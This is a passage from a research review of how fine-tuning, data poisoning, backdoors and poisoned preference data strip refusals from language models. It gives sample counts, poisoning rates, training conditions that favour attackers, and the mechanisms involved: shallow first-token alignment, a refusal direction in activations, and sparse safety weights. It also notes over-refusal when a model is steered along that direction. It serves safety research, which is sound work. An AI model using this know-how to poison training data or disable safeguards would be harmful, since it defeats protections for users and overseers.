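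This test was easier than the one by Yang and colleagues, because its 59 requests came from the same sources as the training samples. Zhan and colleagues also wrote 16 harder requests. The trained model answered ten of these and at first refused the other six. It complied with those six only after several turns of conversation, while the original GPT-4 kept refusing.

OpenAI added a filter for harmful prompts after Zhan and colleagues reported their results, but the researchers' training samples still passed it. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023), however, reports that OpenAI's moderation blocked its harmful datasets from GPT-4 training. The paper also describes training GPT-3.5 on ten harmful examples, but this adds little to the evidence because the model's average harm score was already 4.33 out of 5 before training and rose to 4.85.

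### What the trained models can still do

Neither early study found much damage to the models' general abilities. Severe damage would make the poisoning easy to notice and the harmful answers of little use. Yang and colleagues tested their eight models on six benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and reading. Each model's average score changed by between −1.0 and +2.6 points out of 100. Scores on single benchmarks changed more, but the gains and losses partly cancelled out in the average. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, for example, Falcon-7B-Instruct fell from 27.2 to 20.8 and Baichuan 2-7B-Chat rose from 35.7 to 43.6.

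After fine-tuning, GPT-4 lost between 0.7 and 3.0 points on four of the five benchmarks that Zhan and colleagues used, and gained about one point on the fifth. A weaker model, an uncensored version of Llama 2 70B, had written the responses in the training data, but imitating them did not bring GPT-4 down to that model's level. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the fine-tuned GPT-4 still scored 0.813, compared with 0.690 for the original GPT-3.5 Turbo.

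Yang and colleagues found that their model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, declined as the number of harmful samples grew. An attacker who adds samples beyond the first hundred gains almost no additional compliance and may reduce the quality of the model's answers somewhat.

### Newer models and stronger attackers

Two studies from 2026 extend the finding to newer models, but give the attacker more control than a poisoner has.

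Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GRP-Obliteration*, removed refusals with reinforcement learning. Their training data could be as small as one request for a fake news article, with no answer attached. The model writes eight answers to the request, and a second model, the judge, gives each answer $i$ a score $r_i$. Training then compares each score with the average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the group:

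$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Group Relative Policy Optimization makes answers with a positive $\hat{A}_i$ more likely, while a further penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Developers use it to make models more helpful and better behaved. The researchers reversed this effect by having the judge reward compliance with the harmful request.

They applied the method to 15 models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They scored each result by multiplying the attack success rate by the share of the model's original ability that remained. Training on the single request scored 79% on average, nearly as high as the 81% for a full set of harmful requests. Abliteration, an earlier technique that suppresses refusal by editing the model directly, scored 69%.

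The effect spread far beyond fake news. On Sorry-Bench, a test with 44 categories of harmful request, the attack success rate for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, rose from 13% to 93%, and no category ended below 60%. On StrongREJECT, which also grades how specific and convincing an answer is, the same model reached only 46%, so it may have stopped refusing but often answered poorly. Its score on a benchmark for following detailed instructions also fell from 0.69 to 0.59, a loss hidden in the average by gains on other benchmarks.

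When it announced the study, Microsoft (2026) argued that alignment can be more fragile than developers assume once someone trains the model further. It said the result does not mean that current alignment methods are ineffective.

The result is weak evidence about poisoned data, because the reward caused the harm. If a contributor slipped the same request into a developer's reinforcement learning data, the developer's own judge would score the answers. If that judge favoured refusing such requests, training would strengthen the model's tendency to refuse them.

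In *TamperBench*, presented at the KDD conference in August 2026, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran tests closer to the experiments of 2023. They attacked 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters in nine ways, most of which involve fine-tuning. For each model and attack, they tried 40 configurations and reported the most harmful one that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10%. Every model reached a StrongREJECT score above 0.74, on a scale from 0 to 1, under at least one attack. Plain fine-tuning of all weights on harmful samples produced an average score of 0.82.

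The few larger models tested were no more resistant to this type of attack than smaller ones. With 64 harmful samples, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter models of the same families.

These scores are a worst case. Hossain and colleagues picked the best of many runs using the same benchmark they report, so a single run with untested settings would probably do less damage. Some models already had weak refusals. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before any attack, so the attack accounts for only part of its 0.90 afterwards. The reported models kept their abilities partly because the researchers excluded runs that damaged them. Without that rule, the most harmful configuration for Qwen3-8B cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

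### From a whole dataset to a contribution

The poisoning rate in the 2023 fine-tuning experiments was 100%. A customer of a fine-tuning service can arrange that, but a contributor to someone else's dataset cannot. The contributor also does not choose the number of epochs or the finished model's system prompt.

The spread of compliance to new subjects is the part of the finding most likely to carry over. A contributor would not have to predict what users will ask, because the samples do not teach only the answers they contain. The low number of samples is a less reliable guide. Separating the training objective into harmful samples $H$ and clean samples $C$, with $\ell_i$ as the penalty for sample $i$, shows why:

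$$\sum_{i \in H} \ell_i + \sum_{i \in C} \ell_i.$$

Adding clean samples does not change the first sum, so training still pushes the model to comply, but it must now reduce the second sum as well. Clean samples that show refusals of harmful requests conflict with the harmful samples because they teach the opposite response to the same kind of message, while clean samples on unrelated tasks may not conflict.

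When Qi and colleagues added 100 refusals to the 100 harmful samples used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, the harmfulness rate fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. They then attached a trigger to the harmful samples to create a backdoor, and again added 100 refusals. The rate was 63.3% for requests with the trigger and 4.2% without it. The trigger apparently let the model learn both behaviors, complying when it was present and refusing when it was absent. Trigger-less poison provides no such cue, so refusals elsewhere in the dataset directly weaken it.

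The number of epochs may also matter. Yang and colleagues trained on their samples for 15 or 25 epochs, depending on the model's size, and someone who only contributes data cannot control that number. This concern applies less to Qi and colleagues, whose result with 100 samples hardly depended on the number of epochs. However, they used the same system prompt in training and testing, which leaves more doubt, since a poisoned model might refuse more often under a prompt that its training data did not contain.

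Hossain and colleagues also tested a weaker attack, which is closer to what someone who only contributes training samples could do. They reduced the harmful share of the data to 2% and allowed at most 64 training steps. The StrongREJECT score fell from 0.81 at full strength to 0.56 for Qwen3-8B, and from 0.83 to 0.39 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They applied both limits together, so the drop does not measure the effect of the smaller harmful share alone. Even these lower scores came from the most harmful settings in a 40-trial search, which a contributor cannot run.

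## How much poison is needed in a mixed dataset

Training on a dataset in which only 2% of the samples are harmful can remove most of a model's refusals. Halloran and Bhatt trained four small open models on 5,000 samples, 100 of them harmful, and the models' StrongREJECT scores rose to between 57% and 76%. Their experiment repeated an earlier one by Bowen and colleagues, who used more models and several poisoning rates.

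### Five poisoning rates on 24 models

Bowen and colleagues chose 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They come from eight series, each with several sizes of model: three releases of Llama, two each of Gemma and Qwen, and one of Yi.

Every dataset had 5,000 samples. The harmless samples were book passages split in two, with the first part as the user's message and the second as the response. The harmful samples came from a set of 100 compliant answers in PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. The poisoning rates were 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2%, or 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 harmful samples.

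Training lasted five epochs in batches of four samples, for a total of 6,250 weight updates. At the 2% rate, with the samples in random order, about 485 of those updates would have included at least one harmful sample. Damage was measured as the rise in the StrongREJECT score on 50 requests.

Higher poisoning rates generally did more damage. To find the effect of model size, Bowen and colleagues fitted a regression of the form

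$$\text{rise in score} = \alpha_s + \gamma_p + \beta \log N,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $\alpha_s$ is a constant for each model series and $\gamma_p$ a constant for each poisoning rate. The two constants absorb differences between series and between rates, so $\beta$ reflects how larger and smaller models of the same series differ at the same rate. After five epochs $\beta$ was 0.063, with a standard error of 0.020. If the logarithm is natural, a model with ten times as many parameters gained about 0.145 more on the 0-to-1 scale.

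A slope that large would be very unlikely if size had no effect ($p = 0.001$). However, the paper is inconsistent about whether the standard errors group the results by model or by series. Grouping by series would make the $p$-value less reliable, because there are only eight series.

Gemma 2 broke the pattern, as its larger versions seemed to learn harmful behaviour less readily than its smaller ones. Bowen and colleagues singled out the series after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate how unusual a series is, so they corrected the estimate in two ways. A Bayesian method gave a slope of −0.063 and a 96% probability that the true slope is negative. A second method gave −0.122, with a 95% interval from −0.207 to −0.035. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 was more vulnerable than other models of its size, so the trend may come from an unusually vulnerable small model rather than from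 unusual resistance in the larger ones. Bowen and colleagues also suggest distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, as a possible cause.

They also checked whether the effect of size shrinks at low poisoning rates. It did after one epoch, but they found no sign of shrinking from the second epoch on. They call this analysis exploratory, and it covers no rate below 0.5%.

### The recreation at 2%

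Halloran and Bhatt used only the 2% rate, again training for five epochs with book passages as the harmless data. They tested the models on the full StrongREJECT set.

| Model | Before | After | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.7% | 57.2% | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.2% | 70.9% | 43.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.3% | 76.2% | 55.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.1% | 72.0% | 69.9 |

At 2%, the 5,000-sample dataset contained 100 harmful samples. Over five epochs, the model was trained on 500 harmful samples and 24,500 book passages, counting repeats. The book passages contain no refusals, so the harmful samples were the only data that showed the model how to respond to a harmful request.

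The experiment has no control run on the book passages alone, so the table does not show how much of the rise the harmful samples caused. The passages may do some damage themselves. When Bowen and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini on only book passages, OpenAI's safety test blocked the finished model. The same test blocked GPT-4o in one such run and passed it in another.

Halloran and Bhatt also trained with a learning rate of 0.0005, ten times the one Bowen and colleagues used. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and a higher one generally lets a model learn more from the same number of samples.

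It is also unclear what Halloran and Bhatt mean when they describe the harmful samples as containing "jailbreak instructions". The phrase may refer only to the harmful requests, or it may mean that the samples included extra wording meant to defeat refusals. If they did, the result would be weaker evidence about plain pairs of request and answer.

### Rate or count

Because the dataset size was fixed at 5,000 samples, a higher poisoning rate always meant more harmful samples, so these experiments cannot show whether the rate or the number of harmful samples determines the outcome. The difference matters to someone who contributes to a large dataset, because a dataset ten times as large would need ten times as many harmful samples if the rate determines the outcome, but no more than the smaller one if the number does.

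Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how much poison a backdoor needs. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They pre-trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text. Into this text they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each of which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. They ran every configuration three times, training 72 models in total.

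At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model, trained on the standard amount of text for its size, and 0.00016% for the largest. Because the larger models in this comparison were also trained on more text, the researchers trained the two smaller models on half and twice the standard amount. Changing the amount of text also made little difference.

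The researchers then turned to refusals. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for one epoch on three kinds of sample:

- harmful requests with a trigger, followed by compliant answers
- harmful requests without the trigger, followed by refusals, always in the same number as the compliant answers
- harmless instructions and answers, which made up the rest

They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples, and it had little effect on how often the trigger produced compliance. A formula fitted to the results puts the attack success rate at

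$$\text{ASR} \approx 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{k}},$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $k$ the number of poisoned samples. By this formula, a success rate of 50% takes about 17 poisoned samples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. The poisoning rate falls from 1.7% to 0.02%, while the count barely moves.

The formula is only a rough summary, since Souly and colleagues warn that many others would fit the same data. Their formula for a different backdoor, which made GPT-3.5 Turbo switch from English to German, implies 97% success with 50 poisoned samples in 1,000. In the experiments, the success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 samples. Rounding in the published constants may explain the mismatch.

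Other training conditions mattered more than the amount of clean data. In the German experiment, lowering the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned samples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The order of the data also mattered, and poison worked best when it was mixed in randomly. A contributor can usually expect that order, because developers commonly shuffle their data. When all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, enough harmless data afterwards reduced the success rate to nearly zero. Poison at the end worked if there were at least 100 samples, but it failed when the learning rate declined to zero over the run, which is the schedule Bowen and colleagues used.

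The count of harmful samples can also mean either the number of distinct samples or the total number of times the model sees one. These are equal in a single epoch, but Halloran and Bhatt used 100 samples with 500 presentations in total, so their result is not directly comparable with 100 samples in Souly and colleagues' experiments. In further pre-training tests, Souly and colleagues found that putting many poisoned samples in the same batch made each one less effective. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data.

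### What carries over to poison without a trigger

The figure of 250 documents does not apply to the loss of refusal. It describes a backdoor that produces gibberish, and Anthropic cautions in its summary of the study that bypassing safety guardrails may follow a different pattern. Compliance with harmful requests can be measured only after safety alignment, because a base model has not yet learned to refuse and normally continues a harmful text. This is partly why Souly and colleagues chose gibberish and language switching for their pre-training experiments.

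The fine-tuning result is more relevant here, since it concerns compliance with harmful requests in a model that already refuses them. It suggests that unrelated clean data does little to dilute poison. This probably also holds without a trigger, because unrelated data does not conflict with the harmful samples. Halloran and Bhatt's results fit this, as 4,900 book passages did not protect their models.

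Refusals in the dataset work against the poison when there is no trigger, as they did when Qi and colleagues mixed equal numbers of harmful samples and refusals. Souly and colleagues also included one refusal for every poisoned sample, but their poisoned samples carried a trigger, so the model could learn when to comply and when to refuse. One of their models, trained on 100 poisoned samples in a dataset of 1,000, complied with 96% of the harmful requests that carried the trigger and refused all those without it.

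For trigger-less poison, the important ratio may therefore be the number of harmful samples to the number of refusals, whatever else the dataset contains:

$$\frac{|H|}{|H| + |R|}.$$

Here $H$ is the set of harmful samples and $R$ the set of refusals of harmful requests. The ratio was 100% for Halloran and Bhatt and 50% in the mixture of Qi and colleagues. On this view, 100 harmful samples would do great damage in a large dataset of translations and much less in a developer's alignment data, which is full of refusals. None of these experiments tests the idea directly, which would require holding the number of trigger-less harmful samples fixed while varying the amounts of refusals and unrelated data separately.

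Later clean training may also be less effective when the poison has no trigger. Training on harmless data after the poison erased the backdoor, and the model went back to refusing. But a backdoored model still refuses harmful requests that lack the trigger, so it has existing behavior it could return to. A model poisoned without a trigger has lost that behavior, and ordinary instruction data, which itself weakens refusals somewhat, is unlikely to restore it.

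### Poison in ranked answers

In the classic method of preference learning, developers use pairs of ranked answers to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score $r$. The scores determine the probability that answer $a$ beats answer $b$ for the prompt $x$:

$$p(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big).$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and equal scores give 0.5. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Someone who adds pairs that mark their own answers as better can change the scores, and thereby change the language model.

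In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) carried out such an attack without a trigger. They aimed to make a model mention a chosen company, organisation or group, such as Coca Cola or Pfizer, favourably or unfavourably. They added poisoned pairs to two public datasets: the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, and SHP, which takes its rankings from Reddit votes. The table gives averages over six targets and both sentiments.

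| | HH-RLHF (helpfulness) | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pairs added | 2,000 | 3,500 |
| Size relative to the original data | 4.6% | 1% |
| Accuracy on ordinary pairs, clean reward model | 71.8% | 72.6% |
| Accuracy on ordinary pairs, poisoned reward model | 71.8% | 72.7% |
| Attacker's answer beats the original best answer, clean reward model | 22.2% | 64.7% |
| Attacker's answer beats the original best answer, poisoned reward model | 87.8% | 89.8% |

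The poisoned reward models ranked ordinary answers as accurately as the clean ones did, so a developer who checked only their accuracy would not notice the attack. The attack had a larger effect on HH-RLHF than on SHP, where the clean reward model already preferred the attacker's answers about two-thirds of the time. A language model had written those answers, and their style may explain why the clean model preferred them.

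Baumgärtner and colleagues had the language model write 32 answers to each prompt, then trained it on the highest-scoring answer to each. They did this up to three times. In most experiments, one round was enough to double how often the model mentioned the target in the intended way, and more rounds usually raised the frequency further.

The same poison was also in the supervised fine-tuning data used before this step, because developers often reuse preferred answers there, so the final behaviour does not come from the rankings alone. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that using separate data for the two models weakened the attack.

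There is evidence that a small share of poisoned preference data can change a model's behaviour on ordinary prompts, but it comes from models taught to promote or criticise a subject such as Coca Cola, not to comply with harmful requests. A preference dataset about helpfulness contains few pairs that would teach a model not to mention Coca Cola, whereas one about safety contains many that rank a refusal above a compliant answer, and poison aimed at refusals would have to compete with them.

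In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested 22 models using the question "What do you think?" at the end of the user's message as a trigger. For one attack, they altered 3% of HH-RLHF so that the model would mention a chosen name, such as Tesla or Trump. For the other, they altered 5% of UltraFeedback, a second preference dataset, to make answers less helpful, truthful, honest or obedient to instructions. They trained the models with DPO, which needs no separate reward model.

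The first attack raised the frequency of the chosen name by 0.7 to 82 percentage points, depending on the model. When the trigger was absent, most models mentioned the name about as often as clean models did. A trigger-less attacker wants the behaviour to change without a trigger, so these success rates are weak evidence of how easily the same amount of poison would change a model's behaviour in general.

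Fu and colleagues also found a log-linear relationship between the share of poison and its effect, which is a straight line when one of the two is plotted on a logarithmic scale. They altered existing pairs instead of adding new ones, so the dataset stayed the same size and the share rose with the count. Their finding therefore does not conflict with the claim that the number of poisoned samples needed is nearly constant across dataset sizes.

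### Whether larger models are more vulnerable

Researchers have disagreed since at least 2023 about whether larger models are easier to poison. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reported that they were. With 100 poisoned samples, a model with 3 billion parameters misclassified texts more than twice as often as one with 770 million. But the paper's second attack, which made models give useless answers, had less effect on the largest model, with 11 billion parameters. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) cites an experiment by Rando and Tramèr in which models with 7 and 13 billion parameters were about equally vulnerable to poisoned human feedback. The 2024 paper concludes that the evidence was too limited and contradictory to establish how size affects vulnerability.

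These attacks used triggers, and later studies of triggered attacks have found conflicting effects of model size. In Fu and colleagues' name-mentioning attack, average success in the Qwen2.5 series rose from 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 78 at 14 billion, then fell to 54 at 32 billion. In Llama 2, it fell from 67 points at 7 billion to 12 at 13 billion. Souly and colleagues found that size had almost no effect on their gibberish backdoor.

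The evidence on the loss of refusal without a trigger is more consistent, though there is less of it. Bowen and colleagues found greater damage in larger models of most series, and the four models of Halloran and Bhatt fit that trend. Llama-3.1-8B rose 15.4 points more than Llama-3.2-1B, and Qwen2.5-7B rose 12.2 points more than Qwen2.5-1.5B. The slope that Bowen and colleagues estimated predicts differences of about 13 and 10 points. The agreement is this close partly by luck, because the two teams used different learning rates and judges, and the two Llama models come from different releases.

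Bowen and colleagues offer two explanations. Larger models may learn more from each sample, whatever it contains, or their safety training may be easier to remove. To test this, they propose checking whether larger models also learn harmless behaviour faster from equally small amounts of data.

The trend may also be explained by how harmfulness was measured. StrongREJECT gives higher scores to specific and convincing answers, and larger models usually write better answers. If a small and a large model both stopped refusing entirely, the large one would still score higher. Subtracting the score before training does not remove this advantage, because a model that refuses scores zero however capable it is. The trend therefore shows that poisoned larger models give more harmful answers, but not necessarily that they lose their refusals more easily. Refusal rates for each model size would help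 distinguish the two.

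## Why refusals give way

Fine-tuning on a hundred harmful samples undid the safety training of Llama-2-13B-Chat, which had used about 100,000 examples. Researchers have looked for the cause in the opening words of a refusal, a pattern of activity inside the model, a small share of its weights, and the lasting influence of pre-training. Experiments support each explanation, but most show how to remove refusals rather than how fine-tuning on harmful samples changes the model.

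### A toy model

The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers and describes no real model. Suppose that the chance of refusing a request $x$ is $\sigma(m)$, where $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$ and

$$m = w \cdot \phi(x).$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is a list of numbers of length 1 that represents the request, and $w$ is a list of weights that training can change. A harmful sample carries the penalty $-\log(1-\sigma(m))$, which is large when the model is nearly certain to refuse. One training step of size $\eta$ then changes the weights by

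$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\sigma(m)\,\phi(x).$$

Let $m$ start at 4.6 for every harmful request, and let $\eta$ be 0.5. The table gives the chance of refusal as training repeats a single harmful sample. The last two columns are for requests outside the training data. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between such a request's representation and that of the trained request.

| Steps | Trained request | Unseen request, similarity 0.9 | Unseen request, similarity 0 |
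|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.99 |

Poisoning a model with one kind of harmful request weakens its refusals of other kinds only to the extent that they share a representation. If a model represented fraud and malware in unrelated ways, poisoned samples about fraud would not affect its refusals about malware.

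The toy model also reproduces how a few harmful examples can outweigh thousands of safety examples. A refusal sample raises $m$ by $\eta(1-\sigma(m))$, which is tiny once the model already refuses. Raising the chance of refusal from 0.5 to 0.99 takes about 200 such steps, and going from 0.99 to 0.999 takes about 1,800 more, but five harmful steps undo that last gain. Updates from safety training therefore become tiny long before the margin is large, while the first harmful samples produce the largest updates because the loss is steepest there.

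If a dataset contains $|H|$ harmful samples and $|R|$ refusals of the same request, the two pushes balance when the chance of complying equals $|H|/(|H|+|R|)$. The mixed-data experiments suggested the same ratio, although the toy model assumes training long enough to reach the balance. Unrelated data has similarity 0, so it doesn't affect the balance.

Real models do share something across harmful requests. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned separate copies of a code-writing model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, on 300 harmful samples from each of three collections. Two collections concerned harmful code and the third covered harmful requests in general. They tested the models on three benchmarks of harmful coding requests. Training on the general collection produced the highest attack success rate on every benchmark, between 91.6% and 98.5%. Similarity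 of subject alone would have favoured the two code collections, so the toy model explains why the loss of refusal spread to other subjects but not why the general collection had the largest effect. The collections may also differ in how their answers begin or how clearly those answers comply.

The toy model also keeps $\phi(x)$ fixed and makes only one decision, whether to refuse. A real model's representations change during training, and it writes its response token by token.

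### The opening words of a refusal

Aligned models begin their refusals in very few ways. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its responses to 96.1% of the harmful requests they tested with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They argue that safety training mostly changes the probabilities of these first tokens and leaves the rest of the response much as pre-training shaped it, which they call shallow safety alignment.

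In one experiment, two base models with no safety training were made to begin their responses with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. In ordinary text, writers seldom apologize this way and then supply what they have just declined to give, and the base models had evidently learned that pattern. Beginning with "I apologize" alone left about 14% of responses harmful.

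Qi and colleagues then measured where in a response the aligned and base models differ. They took 330 harmful requests $x$, each with a harmful answer $y$ written by a jailbroken model, and fed each answer to both models one token at a time. At position $k$ they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions for the next token:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\big\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

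Here $\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})$ is the set of probabilities a model assigns to the next token, given the request and the answer so far, and the sum runs over every possible token $v$. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. It was much higher at the first few tokens of a harmful answer than at later ones, where the aligned model's predictions were nearly the same as the base model's.

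A model can pass a safety test in this condition because the probability of a whole harmful answer $h$ is a product:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\,\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

If training makes the first factor nearly zero, the product is nearly zero whatever the second factor is. Ordinary safety training does little to reduce the second factor. People who write example responses don't write ones that start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own responses, and once those nearly always open with a refusal, there are hardly any harmful continuations to penalise.

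When an aligned model is fine-tuned on compliant answers to harmful requests, it initially assigns the lowest probability to the first tokens of those answers, so these tokens incur the highest loss and change the weights most. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful samples in batches of 64. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% before fine-tuning to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The model's predictions changed most for the first few tokens.

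These measurements show a large change at the start of the response, and an intervention suggests that the attack depends on it. When the researchers fine-tuned the model with a penalty that kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values, the attack success rate after 100 harmful samples was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% in ordinary fine-tuning. The effect does not seem limited to older models. *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026) reports attack success rates of 4.3% to 14.0% on five newer models with a baseline named constrained fine-tuning, compared with 96% or more without it.

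The intervention cannot show that fine-tuning leaves the rest of the response untouched, because a model forced to open with a refusal may finish it even if training has changed how it would continue a compliant answer. In another experiment from the same paper, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to return to a refusal after as many as 100 tokens of a harmful answer. When they supplied the first 40 tokens of such an answer, the new model continued harmfully in 4.5% of cases and the original in 57.0%. Fine-tuning on harmful samples still made the new model comply with harmful requests, although the attack success rate was often lower than for the original. If shallowness were the whole explanation, the deeper alignment should have resisted fine-tuning better.

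How shallow alignment is also depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly alignment suppressed each token of 200 unsafe responses. Between positions 20 and 100, suppression averaged 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with a method that trains in stages. Standard DPO's effect at these positions was therefore weaker, but still well above zero.

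### A direction inside the model

Before a model writes its first token, it has already processed the whole request. Each layer of the network adds to a running list of numbers for every token, known as the residual stream, and the values on a given input are the model's activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal in these numbers. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one average from the other:

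$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t).$$

$x_i^{(l)}(t)$ is the activation at layer $l$ and token position $i$ for the instruction $t$. The positions are those of the formatting tokens that the model processes after the instruction and just before its response. Each combination of layer and position gives one candidate direction, and the researchers kept the one that controlled refusal best on a separate set of instructions.

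"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports tests of this direction in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the part of every activation that lies along the direction made the models answer harmful requests they had refused. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

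A shared direction is the kind of common feature that the toy model requires. If harmful requests of every kind shift the activations in the same direction, and later layers produce a refusal in response, then training those layers to ignore the shift for ten requests will weaken refusal for the others too. This holds even if the requests have nothing else in common.

Refusal does not depend entirely on this direction in every model. When the researchers removed it from the weights of Llama-2 7B, the model complied with 79.9% of harmful requests without a system prompt but only 22.6% with its default one, which contains safety instructions. For Qwen 7B, the prompt made little difference (74.8% without it and 79.2% with it). The models mostly kept their abilities, but their scores on TruthfulQA fell, as Yang and colleagues had seen after fine-tuning on harmful samples. Arditi and colleagues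 point out that TruthfulQA covers misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the subjects that models refuse. The shared side effect is weak evidence that removing the direction and fine-tuning on harmful samples damage the same thing.

Later work has found more than one such direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal, according to *Minionese* (2026), a paper on the safety of multilingual models. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. The directions differed, but those for safety and content policy were closer to each other than to those for requests that were unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off, in which more refusals came with more needless ones. Sparse autoencoders,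 which break activations down into simpler features, showed a core shared by all the kinds of refusal and features specific to each.

If refusals on different subjects share a core, fine-tuning on harmful samples about one subject could still damage refusals on another. The differences between types of refusal suggest that this fine-tuning should affect safety refusals more than a model's admissions that it cannot do something.

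The larger gap is that Arditi and colleagues did not test fine-tuning. They removed the direction by hand and used no harmful answers, so their experiment shows that losing the direction is enough to lose refusals, but not that harmful samples work by suppressing it. They also caution that the direction's meaning is unclear, and that it might stand for something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

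### A small share of the weights

Refusals could be easy to lose because few weights support them. To find those weights, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, scored every weight $W_{ij}$ in Llama-2 chat models by

$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\big|W_{ij}\cdot\nabla_{W_{ij}}\mathcal{L}(x)\big|.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the model's loss on the example $x$, and $\nabla_{W_{ij}}\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the rate at which that loss changes with the weight $W_{ij}$. The score therefore estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. The researchers calculated it once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary instructions, then selected the weights that ranked high on the refusals but not on the ordinary instructions.

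When Wei and colleagues deleted the top weights for safety without the exclusion, the 7-billion-parameter model stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six general tasks fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. With the exclusion, deleting less than 3% of the weights raised the attack success rate to close to 100% and kept accuracy above 0.5. Another method removed whole patterns from each weight matrix instead of single weights, and gave a similar result with about 2.5% of the patterns. The researchers scored responses by keyword matching, so part of the rise in attack success may be nonsense counted as compliance.

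If fine-tuning did its damage by changing these weights, freezing them should prevent the damage. Wei and colleagues tested this with ordinary instruction data from the Alpaca dataset, not harmful samples.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 training examples | 50 training examples | 100 training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 28.83% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.05% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
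| 67.27% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

The entries are attack success rates after fine-tuning. Freezing helped when there were ten examples, but with 100 it made almost no difference until two-thirds of the weights were frozen, and only a small difference then. Training can therefore make the model stop refusing by changing weights other than those it originally needed to refuse. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning opens new routes around the old mechanism. Fine-tuning on harmful samples, which push towards compliance more directly than Alpaca does, would presumably open such routes at least as easily, but the paper's freezing test did not include harmful samples.

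The sparsity result therefore explains why deliberate editing works so well, but only partly explains why fine-tuning does. It comes entirely from Llama-2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

### The pull of pre-training

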